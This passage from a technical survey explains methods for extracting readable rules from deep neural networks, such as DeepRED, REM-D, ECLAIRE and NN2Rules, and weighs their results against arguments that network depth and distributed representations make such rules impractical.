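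Biologists had already written rules for promoters. Under these rules, a promoter needs a "contact" region and a suitable "conformation", each of which requires certain nucleotides at certain positions. Tran and d'Avila Garcez inserted the rules into a DBN with two hidden layers and trained it on 10, 30, 50 or 70 sequences. With 50 training sequences, the rules raised accuracy by up to 15 percent, though that is only about three more correct answers in a test set of 20 sequences. The gain shrank with 70 sequences, perhaps because a DBN without the rules could by then learn the same knowledge from the data. Some of the benefit may have come from steadier model selection. Tran and d'Avila Garcez had only 16 sequences for choosing the settings, and the DBNs without the rules that looked best on those 16 did poorly on the test set.

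No expert has written rules for recognising handwritten digits from pixels, so one experiment used rules extracted from a DBN trained on 1,000 images. The rules were inserted into a new DBN, which was then trained on another 19,000 images. It learned faster and ended slightly more accurate than a DBN trained from scratch on all 20,000. The extraction lost some information, but the rules preserved enough of the first network's structure to give the second a better start than random weights.

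Moving rules to a different task gave mixed results. In the 2013 workshop study, an RBM recognised writers with 78.8 percent accuracy. Adding rules from a digit network raised this to 79.4 percent with partial models and 81.2 percent with complete models. In one of the tests on a second set of digits, both kinds of transferred rule reached 66.5 percent, less than the 68.5 percent reached by a support vector machine working directly on the pixels.

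### From belief networks to autoencoders and factories

A stacked autoencoder also learns one layer at a time, so the argument from modularity should apply to it as well. Guoliang Liu and Jianbo Yu, engineers at Tongji University in Shanghai who are interested in monitoring machines and production, have extended the method to autoencoders. They started with DBNs in *Knowledge extraction and insertion to deep belief network for gearbox fault diagnosis* (Yu and Liu, 2020). *Knowledge-based Stacked Denoising Autoencoder* (Liu and Yu, 2022) then used denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore their input from a deliberately corrupted copy.

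Their system extracts confidence rules from each autoencoder and adds classification rules at the top. The classification rules use splits, such as "if h₂ is above 0.771 and h₃ is above 0.867, then promoter", a rule from the promoter problem that is right for 98.6 percent of the cases it covers. The system then inserts both kinds of rule into a new network and fine-tunes it, which Tran and d'Avila Garcez had refused to do. This shifts the purpose of the rules, which now serve as a starting point for a network that fine-tuning then changes.

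The extraction step worked less well than it had for RBMs. Liu and Yu gave a support vector machine the features from one denoising autoencoder and reached 98.0 percent accuracy on handwritten digits. Features computed from the rules gave 94.4 percent and raw pixels 92.4 percent, so the rules kept just over a third of the autoencoder's improvement over raw pixels. With two autoencoders and 100 neurons in the top layer, the network's features gave 98.7 percent and the rules gave 96.0 percent. The difference from the RBM results may be partly due to the classifiers. Liu and Yu list a linear support vector machine as their baseline, while Tran and d'Avila Garcez used a more flexible kind that can compensate for cruder features.

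The system trained more accurate classifiers than the plain stacked autoencoder on eight of nine small standard data sets. On a set of German credit records, for example, it scored 79.1 percent against 71.3. In two larger tests, it raised accuracy at recognising human activities from smartphone sensors from 94.1 to 98.5 percent, but hardly changed the result for handwritten digits from postal mail (97.2 and 97.3 percent). In both larger tests, however, the network with rules also had one more hidden layer than the network without, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the extra layer.

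The most detailed industrial application is to silicon wafers, which manufacturers cut into computer chips. Defective chips form patterns on a wafer, such as a ring at the edge or a scratch, and the pattern is a clue to what went wrong in production. Liu and Yu (2022), in *Application of Neural-symbol Model Based on Stacked Denoising Auto-encoders*, computed features such as shape, brightness and texture from a large collection of real wafer images and trained their system to distinguish eight defect patterns. For the classes, they used weighted M-of-N rules, much like those from Towell and Shavlik's fifth step.

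The system recognised 91.1 percent of the defects, compared with 89.9 percent for the plain stacked autoencoder, 85.6 percent for a DBN with inserted confidence rules and 80.8 percent for an ordinary DBN. On simulated wafers, it led the plain autoencoder by more, with 95.3 percent against 91.3 percent. Liu and Yu also tested how well the learned features separate defective wafers from normal ones. The version with rules detected every wafer that was defective almost all over, while the plain autoencoder detected none of them. Over the other seven patterns, the version with rules detected 91.6 percent on average and the plain autoencoder 92.1 percent, so the rules did not improve detection there overall.

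The best accuracy rose from 89.8 percent with one hidden layer to 91.6 percent with two, then fell to 89.4 percent with three. At each depth, accuracy varied by a few points with the share of the extracted rules that Liu and Yu inserted.

The wafer rules are also much harder to read than the promoter rules. A typical rule for the first hidden layer joins dozens of plain and negated features, numbered up to 51, and a typical second-layer rule joins first-layer neurons numbered up to 79. One class rule takes 3.45 times the number of active neurons in a group of four, subtracts 0.87 times the number active in a group of eleven, and assigns the wafer to class 4 if the result exceeds 4.73. At least two of the four must therefore be active, and if exactly two are, no more than two of the eleven may be. An engineer could follow that step, but to learn what it means for a wafer, they would have to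 look up all fifteen second-layer neurons and then the long list of first-layer neurons behind each one.

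## The case for merging the rules of all layers into one set

With merging, a program traces rules like Liu and Yu's back to the inputs, so the reader doesn't have to. The program replaces each hidden neuron in a rule with the conditions that make it active, one layer after another, until the rule contains only inputs.

The main argument for merging is that people can judge rules about a network's inputs but not rules about its neurons. In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues extract rules for cancer doctors, who understand what it means for a gene to be highly active in a tumour but cannot judge a statement about neuron 12. Their networks distinguish lobular from ductal breast tumours. Among the merged rules that mention the gene CDH1, close to 80 percent of those for lobular tumours set an upper limit on its activity, while all of those for ductal tumours set a lower limit. Biologists had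 already reported low CDH1 activity in lobular tumours, so a doctor can compare the rules with published findings.

Merging also reveals contradictions. The one in Tran's small stacked network appears only when the lower-layer rules replace the neurons in the higher-layer rules. A merging program makes this substitution anyway, so it can delete the impossible rules.

However, merging the rules hides the intermediate steps from the reader. In the master's thesis *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke considered keeping them by bracketing the parts of a rule that came from the same hidden neuron. The brackets might have shown useful concepts the network had formed. Zilke left this for later work because the brackets would prevent the program from deleting some redundant conditions, and the rules would still become harder to understand with every layer.

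### Decision trees between the layers

The merging methods go back to CRED, which Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. CRED passes the training examples through the network and records the activation of every hidden neuron. The tree-learning algorithm C4.5 then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these activations. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1".

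Next, CRED rewrites the tests in that rule in terms of the inputs. For h₂ > 0.5, it labels each training example by whether the test is true or false, and C4.5 builds a second tree that predicts this label from the inputs. A third tree does the same for h₁ ≤ 0.6. CRED then replaces the two tests with the rules from these trees. The method does not assume that neurons are nearly binary, because C4.5 places splits wherever they best help to predict the answer, and it can place several on one neuron.

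In 2016, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended CRED to any number of hidden layers. For each class, DeepRED works as follows:

1. Build a tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer.
2. Collect the different tests in the tree's rules, and build a tree for each test on the layer below.
3. Repeat step 2, one layer at a time, until the trees use only inputs.
4. Go back to the output and replace each test in its rules with the conditions that predict the test, forming every possible combination.
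5. Delete combinations that contradict themselves, and delete redundant conditions from the others.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each lower layer.

The process automatically drops neurons that no tree tests. Zilke points out that the same procedure can also be used to explain a hidden neuron, because removing the layers above it makes it an output.

### A small example

Suppose a network decides whether to open a valve from a temperature t and a pressure p, both between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer has neurons a₁ and a₂, and the second has b₁ and b₂. The tree for the output gives a single rule:

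- Open if b₁ > 0.5 and b₂ ≤ 0.3.

Two trees on the first hidden layer predict the two tests:

- b₁ > 0.5 if a₁ > 0.6, or if a₁ ≤ 0.6 and a₂ > 0.7.
- b₂ ≤ 0.3 if a₂ ≤ 0.4, or if a₂ > 0.4 and a₁ > 0.8.

Each test has two alternatives, so there are four combinations. Both combinations that contain "a₁ ≤ 0.6 and a₂ > 0.7" are contradictory. One would need a₂ to be above 0.7 and at most 0.4, and the other would need a₁ to be at most 0.6 and above 0.8. In one of the remaining two, a₁ > 0.8 makes a₁ > 0.6 redundant. This leaves:

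- Open if a₁ > 0.6 and a₂ ≤ 0.4.
- Open if a₁ > 0.8 and a₂ > 0.4.

Trees on the inputs then predict these four tests:

- a₁ > 0.6 if t > 0.5, or if t ≤ 0.5 and p > 0.8.
- a₁ > 0.8 if t > 0.7.
- a₂ ≤ 0.4 if p > 0.3.
- a₂ > 0.4 if p ≤ 0.3.

A second round of substitution gives three rules without any hidden neurons:

- Open if t > 0.5 and p > 0.3.
- Open if t ≤ 0.5 and p > 0.8.
- Open if t > 0.7 and p ≤ 0.3.

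An operator can check this policy directly. The valve opens above a moderate temperature at normal pressure and above a higher temperature at low pressure. At very high pressure, it opens even at low temperatures.

The example stays small because half of the first four combinations cancel out. In general, a rule with y tests and z alternatives for each test expands into zʸ combinations. With five tests and ten alternatives for each, one rule becomes 100,000, and the next layer multiplies these again.

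### How often DeepRED finished

Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five small networks. One solved an easy version of digit recognition, with 784 pixels as inputs and hidden layers of ten and five neurons. The paper calls this task "1 vs. rest", but "1" is the class number, and a footnote in Zilke's thesis explains that the network separated zeros from other digits. Another network recognised letters from 16 measurements of their shape, and the rules had to tell one letter from the others. Two networks learned artificial problems with five inputs. Zilke and colleagues built the last network by hand to compute the parity of eight inputs (whether an odd number of them are true).

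The experiments varied how early C4.5 stopped growing its trees, how much of the training data it used, and whether unimportant inputs were removed first. Each run could use up to 10,000 megabytes of memory and last up to 24 hours.

| Network | Layer sizes | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Letters | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
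| Artificial problem I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial problem II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Parity | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In all, 65 of 141 runs failed, or 46 percent. The out-of-memory failures all happened during merging, usually while the program was combining the first two sets of rules. The runs that exceeded the time limit had large training sets, and most of them were still building trees. One run on the digit images extracted 275,104 rules, but the program could not compute their fidelity within the 24-hour limit.

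The number of inputs does not fully explain the failures, since 25 of 36 runs failed on artificial problem I, which has only five inputs. Its correct answers depend on comparisons such as whether x₃ is greater than x₄. A single neuron can make this comparison with weights of 1 and −1, but a decision tree can only compare an input with a fixed number, so it has to approximate the slanted boundary in steps. Zilke notes that in the worst case C4.5 needs a separate split for every training example. The parity network never failed, although it has five hidden layers and its exact rules contain 1,024 conditions. All its inputs are true or false, and each neuron combines only a few others.

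In artificial problem I, an example belongs to class 2 if x₁ = x₂, if x₁ > x₂ and x₃ > 0.4, or if x₃ > x₄ > x₅ and x₂ > 0. Otherwise it belongs to class 1. In a successful run, DeepRED described the network with four rules for class 1, which contain twelve conditions in total and agree with the network on about 93 percent of the test examples. One rule is "if x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0.75 and x₃ ≤ 0.38, then class 1", where the threshold of 0.38 is close to the true 0.4. Leaving out any of the four rules lowers fidelity by at least four points, but none of them reflects the comparison of x₃, x₄ and x₅.

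For the digit images, DeepRED produced either one rule with a single condition and 87 percent fidelity, or rules with 120,426 conditions and 94 percent fidelity. A decision tree trained only on the network's outputs reached about 94 percent with eight conditions.

### Removing inputs before the extraction

The four-rule description ignores x₄ and x₅ because Zilke and colleagues had disconnected those inputs. They borrowed this step from RxREN, a black-box method that switches off one input at a time, measures how much worse the network performs, and removes the least important inputs as long as the total loss of accuracy stays under a limit. They set the limit at 5 or 10 percent.

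Zilke first tested this step on a network for the digit images. Removing the 127 least important of the 784 pixels slightly improved its accuracy, and removing 204 lowered its accuracy on test data by less than 0.3 percentage points. By the time only 355 pixels were left, the test error had risen from 4.7 to 12.5 percent.

Pruning with the 5 percent limit shortened the rules in every case that Zilke and colleagues could compare. In eight of 13 cases, DeepRED finished only because of pruning, and all four successful runs on the digit images needed it. Fidelity did not generally decline, and for artificial problem I the stronger pruning gave both the shortest and the most faithful rules. But for the digit images, the 10 percent limit made fidelity much worse.

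But pruning changes the network that the rules describe. If a network uses x₄ and x₅ in a small share of its decisions, disconnecting them removes behaviour that a reader looking for faults might want to see.

Using fewer training examples is another way to save time and memory. Zilke and colleagues had expected more data to give better rules. Fidelity rose when they went from 10 to 25 percent of the data, but beyond that it often fell on the letters and artificial problem II, for reasons they could not explain.

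### Merging earlier with REM-D

DeepRED builds all its trees before it merges anything, so it spends time on tests that merging later removes. In the valve example, the trees for the second hidden layer contain six different tests on a₁ and a₂. DeepRED would build a tree on the inputs for each test, but only four of the tests remain after the first merge.

REM-D, the method of Shams and colleagues, merges the rules of each layer as soon as they are available. It deletes contradictions and redundant conditions, then builds trees only for the remaining tests. It also replaces C4.5 with its successor, C5.0, which is faster, uses less memory and builds smaller sets of rules. REM-D assigns a new case to the class with the most satisfied rules in the final set.

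These changes save work in practice, but the worst case remains exponential. A tree built from n training examples can contain up to n − 1 tests, and each test needs its own tree on the layer below. With 1,000 examples, one tree could lead to 999 trees on the next layer and about a million on the one after that. Shams and colleagues give nᵏ and zʸ as the dominant terms in the running time, where k is the number of hidden layers and zʸ is the number of combinations from a rule with y tests. They add that C5.0 prunes its trees so heavily that the worst case seldom occurs.

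They tested REM-D on data from 1,980 breast cancer patients, using networks that took the activity of about 1,000 genes as input and had hidden layers of 128 and 16 neurons. One network predicted whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps predict whether hormone therapy will work. The extracted rules matched its predictions for 92.6 percent of test patients and were just over three percentage points less accurate than the network. Half of the extractions gave 103 rules or fewer, with about five conditions each, and took less than two minutes.

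For the lobular and ductal tumours, the rules agreed with the network on 88.4 percent of patients and were right for 88.6 percent. Always answering "ductal" would have been right more often, because 91.3 percent of the patients had ductal tumours. Shams and colleagues had taken the unequal classes into account in training, so accuracy is a poor guide here. The AUC is a better measure because guessing scores 50 percent however unequal the classes are. In a later test of the same task, the network had an AUC of 88.4 percent and REM-D's rules had an AUC of 74.5 percent.

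### Translating whole rules with ECLAIRE

The later test comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, ECLAIRE, avoids the combinations altogether by connecting every hidden layer directly to the network's answer and directly to the inputs:

1. For each hidden layer, use C5.0 to learn rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations.
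2. For each of these rules, label every training example true or false according to whether it satisfies the whole body of the rule.
3. Use C5.0 again to learn rules that predict this label from the inputs.
4. Attach the class of the original rule to every input rule that predicts "true".
5. Put the input rules from all layers into one set, and let them vote on new cases.

In the valve example, ECLAIRE would build one tree on t and p to predict whether the whole condition "b₁ > 0.5 and b₂ ≤ 0.3" holds. It would handle the first hidden layer separately, extracting rules that predict "open" directly from a₁ and a₂ and then translating each rule into conditions on t and p.

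If a rule has two tests with N₁ and N₂ alternatives, REM-D and DeepRED produce N₁ × N₂ combinations. ECLAIRE translates each rule as a unit, so two rules with N₁ and N₂ translations give N₁ + N₂ rules. When ECLAIRE uses C5.0, its running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, for d hidden layers, N training examples and m neurons in the widest layer. It can also process the layers in parallel because it handles each one independently.

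Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0. The table leaves out DeepRED, which never had clearly higher fidelity than REM-D and always took longer. All figures are averages over five splits of the data.

| Task | Hidden layers | REM-D fidelity | REM-D rules | REM-D seconds | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | ECLAIRE seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
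| Exclusive or | 64-32-16 | 88.2% | 3,337 | 116 | 91.4% | 87 | 4 |
| Oestrogen receptors | 128-16 | 92.3% | 1,573 | 155 | 94.7% | 48 | 61 |
| Tumour type | 128-16 | 89.4% | 71 | 129 | 89.4% | 30 | 54 |
| Gamma rays | 64-32-16 | 81.1% | 3,617 | 356 | 87.4% | 396 | 58 |
| Neutrinos | 128-64-32-16-8 | 87.3% | 1,183 | 2,981 | 94.6% | 1,485 | 2,931 |
| 26 letters | 128-64 | 4.0% | 13,144 | 1,577 | 55.7% | 1,219 | 473 |

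In the exclusive-or task, only the first two of ten inputs matter. ECLAIRE's rules seldom use the other eight, whereas many rules from REM-D and DeepRED depend on them. Some of the older methods' extra rules are evidently artifacts of the extraction.

The neutrino network is the deepest, with 248 neurons in five hidden layers, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues extracted its rules from about 130,000 examples. REM-D finished within their six-hour limit only when they stopped its trees from splitting groups smaller than 2.5 percent of the data, which made its rules crude. ECLAIRE could split much smaller groups and matched the network much more closely, but it took almost as long and returned more rules. It produced 1,485 rules with nearly six conditions each, which few people would read. The two breast cancer networks have more weights, about 130,000 each, mostly on the connections from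 the genes.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well all the methods perform, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set the minimum group size to the value that gave the best results on the test data. They also acknowledge that ECLAIRE needs careful tuning of this setting for each task.

The letter task shows a weakness of translating whole rules. The network classified 95 percent of the letters correctly, but ECLAIRE's rules agreed with it on only 55.7 percent. With 26 classes, few examples satisfy any one rule, so C5.0 has to learn from a few "true" labels among thousands of "false" ones. A different tree-learning algorithm, CART, raised the fidelity to 85.3 percent but produced 3,706 rules of about twelve conditions each. REM-D was no better than guessing on this task with C5.0, and it reached only 11.1 percent with CART.

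The two teams, which share members, disagree about why the number of rules from REM-D varies so widely. In the oestrogen receptor task, the standard deviation was 2,936 rules, almost twice the average. Shams and colleagues had suggested that random starting weights make some networks easier to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame the merging. Decision trees change a lot when the training examples change slightly, and substitution multiplies these differences. Their explanation fits the evidence better, because ECLAIRE's standard deviation for the same networks was only 15.

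In the neutrino task, giving ECLAIRE half the training examples halved both the time it took and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point. Using only every third hidden layer had a similar effect, which suggests that the layers contain much of the same information about the answer.

ECLAIRE derives rules for the network's answer from each hidden layer and combines their predictions by vote. The final rules don't describe how one layer uses another, which DeepRED and REM-D at least attempt to do. This is no loss for someone who wants to predict the network's decisions from its inputs.

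### Binary layers and exact rules

DEXiRE also merges rules by substitution, but the rules it merges are simpler. It turns the activation of each hidden neuron into a binary value and finds Boolean rules for the hidden layers. It finds another set of rules that links the first hidden layer to the inputs, then joins all the sets by substitution. Statistical tests and a check for contradictions remove rules that are rare, redundant or impossible. With one binary value per neuron, the rules for a layer of 16 neurons can use only 16 propositions and their negations, while DeepRED's trees can split each neuron's activation at many thresholds. In its developers' experiments, DEXiRE had about the same accuracy and fidelity as ECLAIRE, with up to 74 percent fewer conditions and shorter running times.

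All these methods approximate the network, but Lal and Mithal (2022) designed *NN2Rules* to extract rules that give the same output as the network on every possible input. It applies to networks with a yes-or-no output and inputs that are categories, such as colour or size. Numerical inputs have to be sorted into ranges first. The method relies on rectified linear neurons, whose output is either zero or a weighted sum. Within a suitable group of inputs, every neuron is therefore a linear function of the network's inputs, however many layers lie below it.

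In their example, a network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). The variables are 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. There are two hidden neurons:

- n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
- n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

ReLU is the rectified linear function. The network outputs "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is above zero. For a big red tomato, n₁ = 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ = 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the total is 1 and the output is "ripe". A medium red one gives the same result. For all other tomatoes, both neurons are 0 and the total is −1. The exact rules are "if red and big, then ripe", "if red and medium, then ripe" and "otherwise not ripe".

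NN2Rules finds such rules without trying every input. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, it considers the features in a fixed order and looks for partial descriptions of an input that are enough to determine whether the neuron is active. For example, "yellow" alone determines that n₁ is 0, because even a big yellow tomato gives a negative total. The method stores each description with the linear function that the neuron computes for matching inputs.

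For a neuron in a later layer, the program combines the descriptions from the neurons below, adds their linear functions with the right weights, and searches again within each combination. If p neurons have n descriptions each, there can be nᵖ combinations. Keeping the features in a fixed order avoids most of this work. Two descriptions are then compatible only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one, as with "red" and "red, small", so the program can sort the lists and compare them in a single pass.

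Lal and Mithal also allow logistic neurons, but the method treats these as step functions, so the guarantee of identical answers holds only for rectified linear neurons. The guarantee also limits how short the rules can be, because NN2Rules has to continue until every answer is certain, whereas a decision tree can stop early and accept some errors. If the answer depends on every feature, as it does for parity, the method needs a separate rule for each possible input. Ten features with four categories each allow more than a million inputs.

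## The case that depth and distributed representation defeat rule extraction

NN2Rules can need a million rules for ten inputs, and DeepRED ran out of memory or time in nearly half of its runs. Better programs might solve such problems, but some researchers argue that a deep network stores its knowledge in a form that no readable set of rules can match. Odense describes a practical version of this objection, which is that networks have too many parameters and spread their concepts over too many neurons. He also describes a philosophical version, in which networks work in a fundamentally different way from logic, so there are no rules to find.

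People who develop extraction methods concede much of the practical objection. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) states that combinatorial searches for rules do not scale to current networks, and gives as an example the search through ordered input patterns, which d'Avila Garcez had helped to invent. It adds that extraction from DBNs is fast and effective in the first layer but loses accuracy in higher layers. Odense thinks it reasonable to assume that in many cases no interpretable set of rules can represent the network. After measuring individual layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggested that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic (*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2020). There is also little experience with very deep networks. The systematic review *Rule-Extraction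 Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) found that most extraction methods were proposed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

Sceptics argue that single hidden neurons mean little, that good rules take too much computation to find, and that the rules for a deep function become too long once a program removes the intermediate layers. The first claim threatens methods that read a network one layer at a time, and the third threatens methods that merge the layers' rules into one set.

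### Neurons that mean little on their own

Odense traces the philosophical objection to Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who argued in 1988 that neural networks work at a "subsymbolic" level. On this view, because representations are distributed, some ideas can be fully explained only in terms of neurons, not in terms of other ideas. Such an idea may be confirmed by logic afterwards, but it did not come from logical reasoning.

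Suppose three binary neurons encode eight animals, each as a different pattern, and the first neuron is active for the horse, the trout, the wasp and the owl. An extraction program can state exactly when this neuron is active, but no ordinary concept covers those four animals and leaves out the other four. A network with one neuron per animal would be easier to interpret, but it would need eight neurons instead of three.

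In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) explain why depth makes hidden neurons harder to understand. In the first hidden layer, a reader can work out what activates a neuron because its connections come directly from the inputs. In the last hidden layer, the reader can see how a neuron affects the output. For a neuron in between, the immediate causes and effects are other hidden neurons.

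Neurons in the same layer also act jointly. Suppose a neuron two layers up computes the exclusive or of h₁ and h₂. Activating h₁ then switches that neuron on if h₂ is inactive and off if h₂ is active, so any description of h₁'s effect must mention h₂. In a large network, the description might have to mention hundreds of other neurons.

Frosst and Hinton add that a deep network can make reliable decisions by combining very many weak statistical regularities. Some of these are true of the world and others are accidents of the training data, and nothing in the network distinguishes them. Although Hinton had pioneered DBNs, he and Frosst thought it "wise to abandon the idea" of explaining decisions through individual hidden neurons, and instead trained a decision tree to imitate the network's answers.

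These points are strong objections to methods that treat each neuron as a named concept, as KBANN did. They are weaker objections to rules in general, because a conjunction can describe a pattern over several neurons. "Horse if h₁ and h₃ and not h₂" can be exact and short even though h₁ has no meaning of its own. Logical formulas can also express interactions between neurons, such as "exactly one of h₁ and h₂".

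Weak influences are harder to handle. If a neuron has 100 equally weighted inputs and becomes active when at least half of them are active, the rule 50-of-100 describes it exactly. But someone who learns that 50 of 100 obscure conditions held still has little idea why the network gave its answer. Thrun noted in the 1990s that translating a network neuron by neuron is easier when connections are sparse and activations are binary, and that some methods relied on special training or architectures to get such networks.

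Frosst and Hinton base their argument on how networks are built. They did not measure how well rules describe hidden neurons, so their argument does not establish how many networks depend on thousands of weak regularities. When a network relies on a few strong regularities, the risk that some are accidental is a reason to extract rules, as with the hospital model.

### Networks and logic can express the same functions

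Logic can express every function that a finite feedforward network can compute. If it could not, the philosophical objection would be decisive. *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, by Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, gives a simple proof for networks whose inputs and outputs are true or false. A program tries every input pattern and writes one rule for each output that becomes active. For instance, if the output is active when p is true and q is false, the program writes "active if p and not q". The resulting list of rules reproduces the network's answers exactly, whatever the network's architecture.

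Such a list has little practical use. Lehmann and colleagues remark that it is typically as hard to understand as the network, and even small images allow far too many input patterns to try them all.

Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger, in *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, use the network's layers instead. Their program finds confirming and disconfirming rules for each neuron, as KT does, then merges them by substitution. They prove that this method always gives a correct formula for a feedforward network of threshold neurons.

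Neurons with continuous activations need more care, but Odense concludes that in most cases a logical system can represent a network as accurately as desired. However, this system may be "no more interpretable than the network". For the purposes of explanation, Odense sees complexity as the only theoretical difference between networks and logical systems.

Logical formulas can also be translated into networks. Tran and d'Avila Garcez translate them into Logical Boltzmann Machines, which need one hidden neuron for each conjunction, and show how to keep the number of conjunctions small. For example, "x or y or z" is true for seven of the eight possible assignments, but it needs only three neurons because it can be rewritten as "x, or (y and not x), or (z and not x and not y)".

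In one test, the formula required 20 variables to be true, along with at least one of ten alternatives. Ten hidden neurons are enough for this formula, although it has 1,023 solutions among about a billion possible assignments. Tran and d'Avila Garcez found every solution after drawing about 7.5 million samples from the network, less than 0.75 percent of the number of possible assignments. The time needed still grew exponentially with the number of alternatives. On general satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment makes a formula true, their method handled up to about 200 variables but was far less efficient than ordinary solvers.

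Building a network from a formula cannot show that a trained network contains a short formula. Tran and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that earlier work on extracting rules from RBMs and inserting rules into them, including their own, has no comparable proof of soundness.

Nor does an exact formula have to reflect the network's reasoning. Lehmann and colleagues prove that a set of rules without redundancy is unique if the rules contain no negation, but that with negation there can be several. Take the statement that x, y and z are not all equal. It has two equally short descriptions:

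- (x and not y) or (y and not z) or (z and not x)
- (y and not x) or (z and not y) or (x and not z)

Both formulas are correct for every input, yet they share no conjunction. The network's inputs and outputs alone give no basis for choosing between them as accounts of how the network reached its answer. Logical equivalents of the network therefore exist, and the dispute is about how large they are and what they mean.

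### The cost of finding the rules

A conjunction can include each input as a plain literal, include it as a negated literal, or leave it out. With n inputs, this gives 3ⁿ possible conjunctions, or about 10³⁷⁴ for an image of 784 pixels. No program can test them all, so rule extraction by search is feasible only if the search can skip almost all of them.

Complexity theory gives some grounds for pessimism. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, reports a result Golea published in 1996 that in many cases it is NP-hard both to extract rules from a trained network and to learn them directly from data. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including satisfiability. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts believe that no fast method exists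 for any NP-hard problem.

A program that always found the shortest exact description of a network could solve every satisfiability problem. Such a problem consists of clauses, like "x or not y or z", that must all be true. A separate hidden neuron can compute each clause, and an output neuron can check whether all of them hold. If the problem has no solution, the output is never active, and the shortest correct description of the network is "never".

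The network in this argument has only one hidden layer, so depth does not cause the difficulty. Golea's result is also not a reason to abandon the network and learn rules directly from the data, which can be just as hard.

Even after a program has extracted rules, checking them can be hard. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) asks whether a set of rules contradicts itself and whether it determines the output for every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard if the rules may combine linear inequalities, such as 2x₁ − x₂ > 3. For such problems, a single counterexample is easy to verify, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case.

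Hardness results describe the worst case, however, and ordinary networks may be easier. Bader and colleagues' program adds inputs from the largest weight to the smallest. When a set of inputs guarantees that a neuron will be active, the program skips every larger set that contains it. When a branch of the search cannot lead to a guarantee, the program skips the neighbouring branches with smaller weights. On random neurons with up to 20 inputs, an improved version examined only about four candidates for each rule it found.

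The main obstacle was that the number of rules grew exponentially with the number of inputs, which a faster search could not change. If a neuron has 20 equally weighted inputs and needs at least 10 of them to be active, a complete description contains 184,756 conjunctions.

M-of-N rules can shorten the list, since the same neuron needs only one, 10-of-20. They can also shorten the search. With 20 inputs whose signs are already known, there are 10,485,760 possible M-of-N rules, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez sort the inputs by the size of their weights and consider only the first one, the first two, the first three and so on, with each possible value of M. This leaves 210 rules to test, apart from the trivial ones that are always true or always false.

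The ordered search finds the best M-of-N rule if every combination of inputs can occur, but it can miss that rule if inputs are correlated. For example, if two inputs with large weights are always active together, the second adds no information, while a third input with a smaller weight would. The exponential number of candidates is a serious obstacle to finding exact conjunctions, but a much smaller one to finding good approximations.

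Information from inside the network may also help. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. It assumes that the network linearly encodes the tree's intermediate steps, meaning that for each node, a weighted sum of activations gives the truth value of the conjunction of all tests between the root and that node. Many neurons may contribute to the sum, so a distributed representation does not prevent extraction. The guarantee does not cover networks that lack this linear encoding.

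### How flattening makes rules longer

The claim about depth is easiest to test on parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are true. With eight inputs, every conjunction in a correct DNF must include all eight, because changing any one of them changes the answer. Each conjunction therefore covers a single input pattern. Since 128 patterns have an odd number of true inputs, the DNF needs 128 conjunctions and 1,024 literals. Exact rules for the parity network that Zilke and colleagues gave to DeepRED need just as many.

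The description is much shorter if it keeps intermediate propositions. Four rules can compute the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, of x₃ and x₄, and so on. Two more rules combine the four results in pairs, and a last rule combines the remaining two. Each step has the form "z if and only if (x and not y) or (y and not x)", which contains four literals in its body. Seven steps make 28 literals, and the difference grows quickly with the number of inputs:

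| Inputs | Literals in one set of input rules | Literals with intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 12 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 28 |
| 16 | 524,288 | 60 |
| 32 | about 69 billion | 124 |

The sceptics are right that, for functions like parity, merging all layers into conjunctions of inputs cannot give a readable result. Parity also supports keeping the layers separate, but only because each intermediate proposition, such as "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", is easy to understand. A trained network need not learn such clear propositions, and if its intermediate neurons have no clear meaning, even a short chain of rules may explain little. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also warn that rules for many layers soon become too complex for a person to understand unless each part is exceedingly simple.

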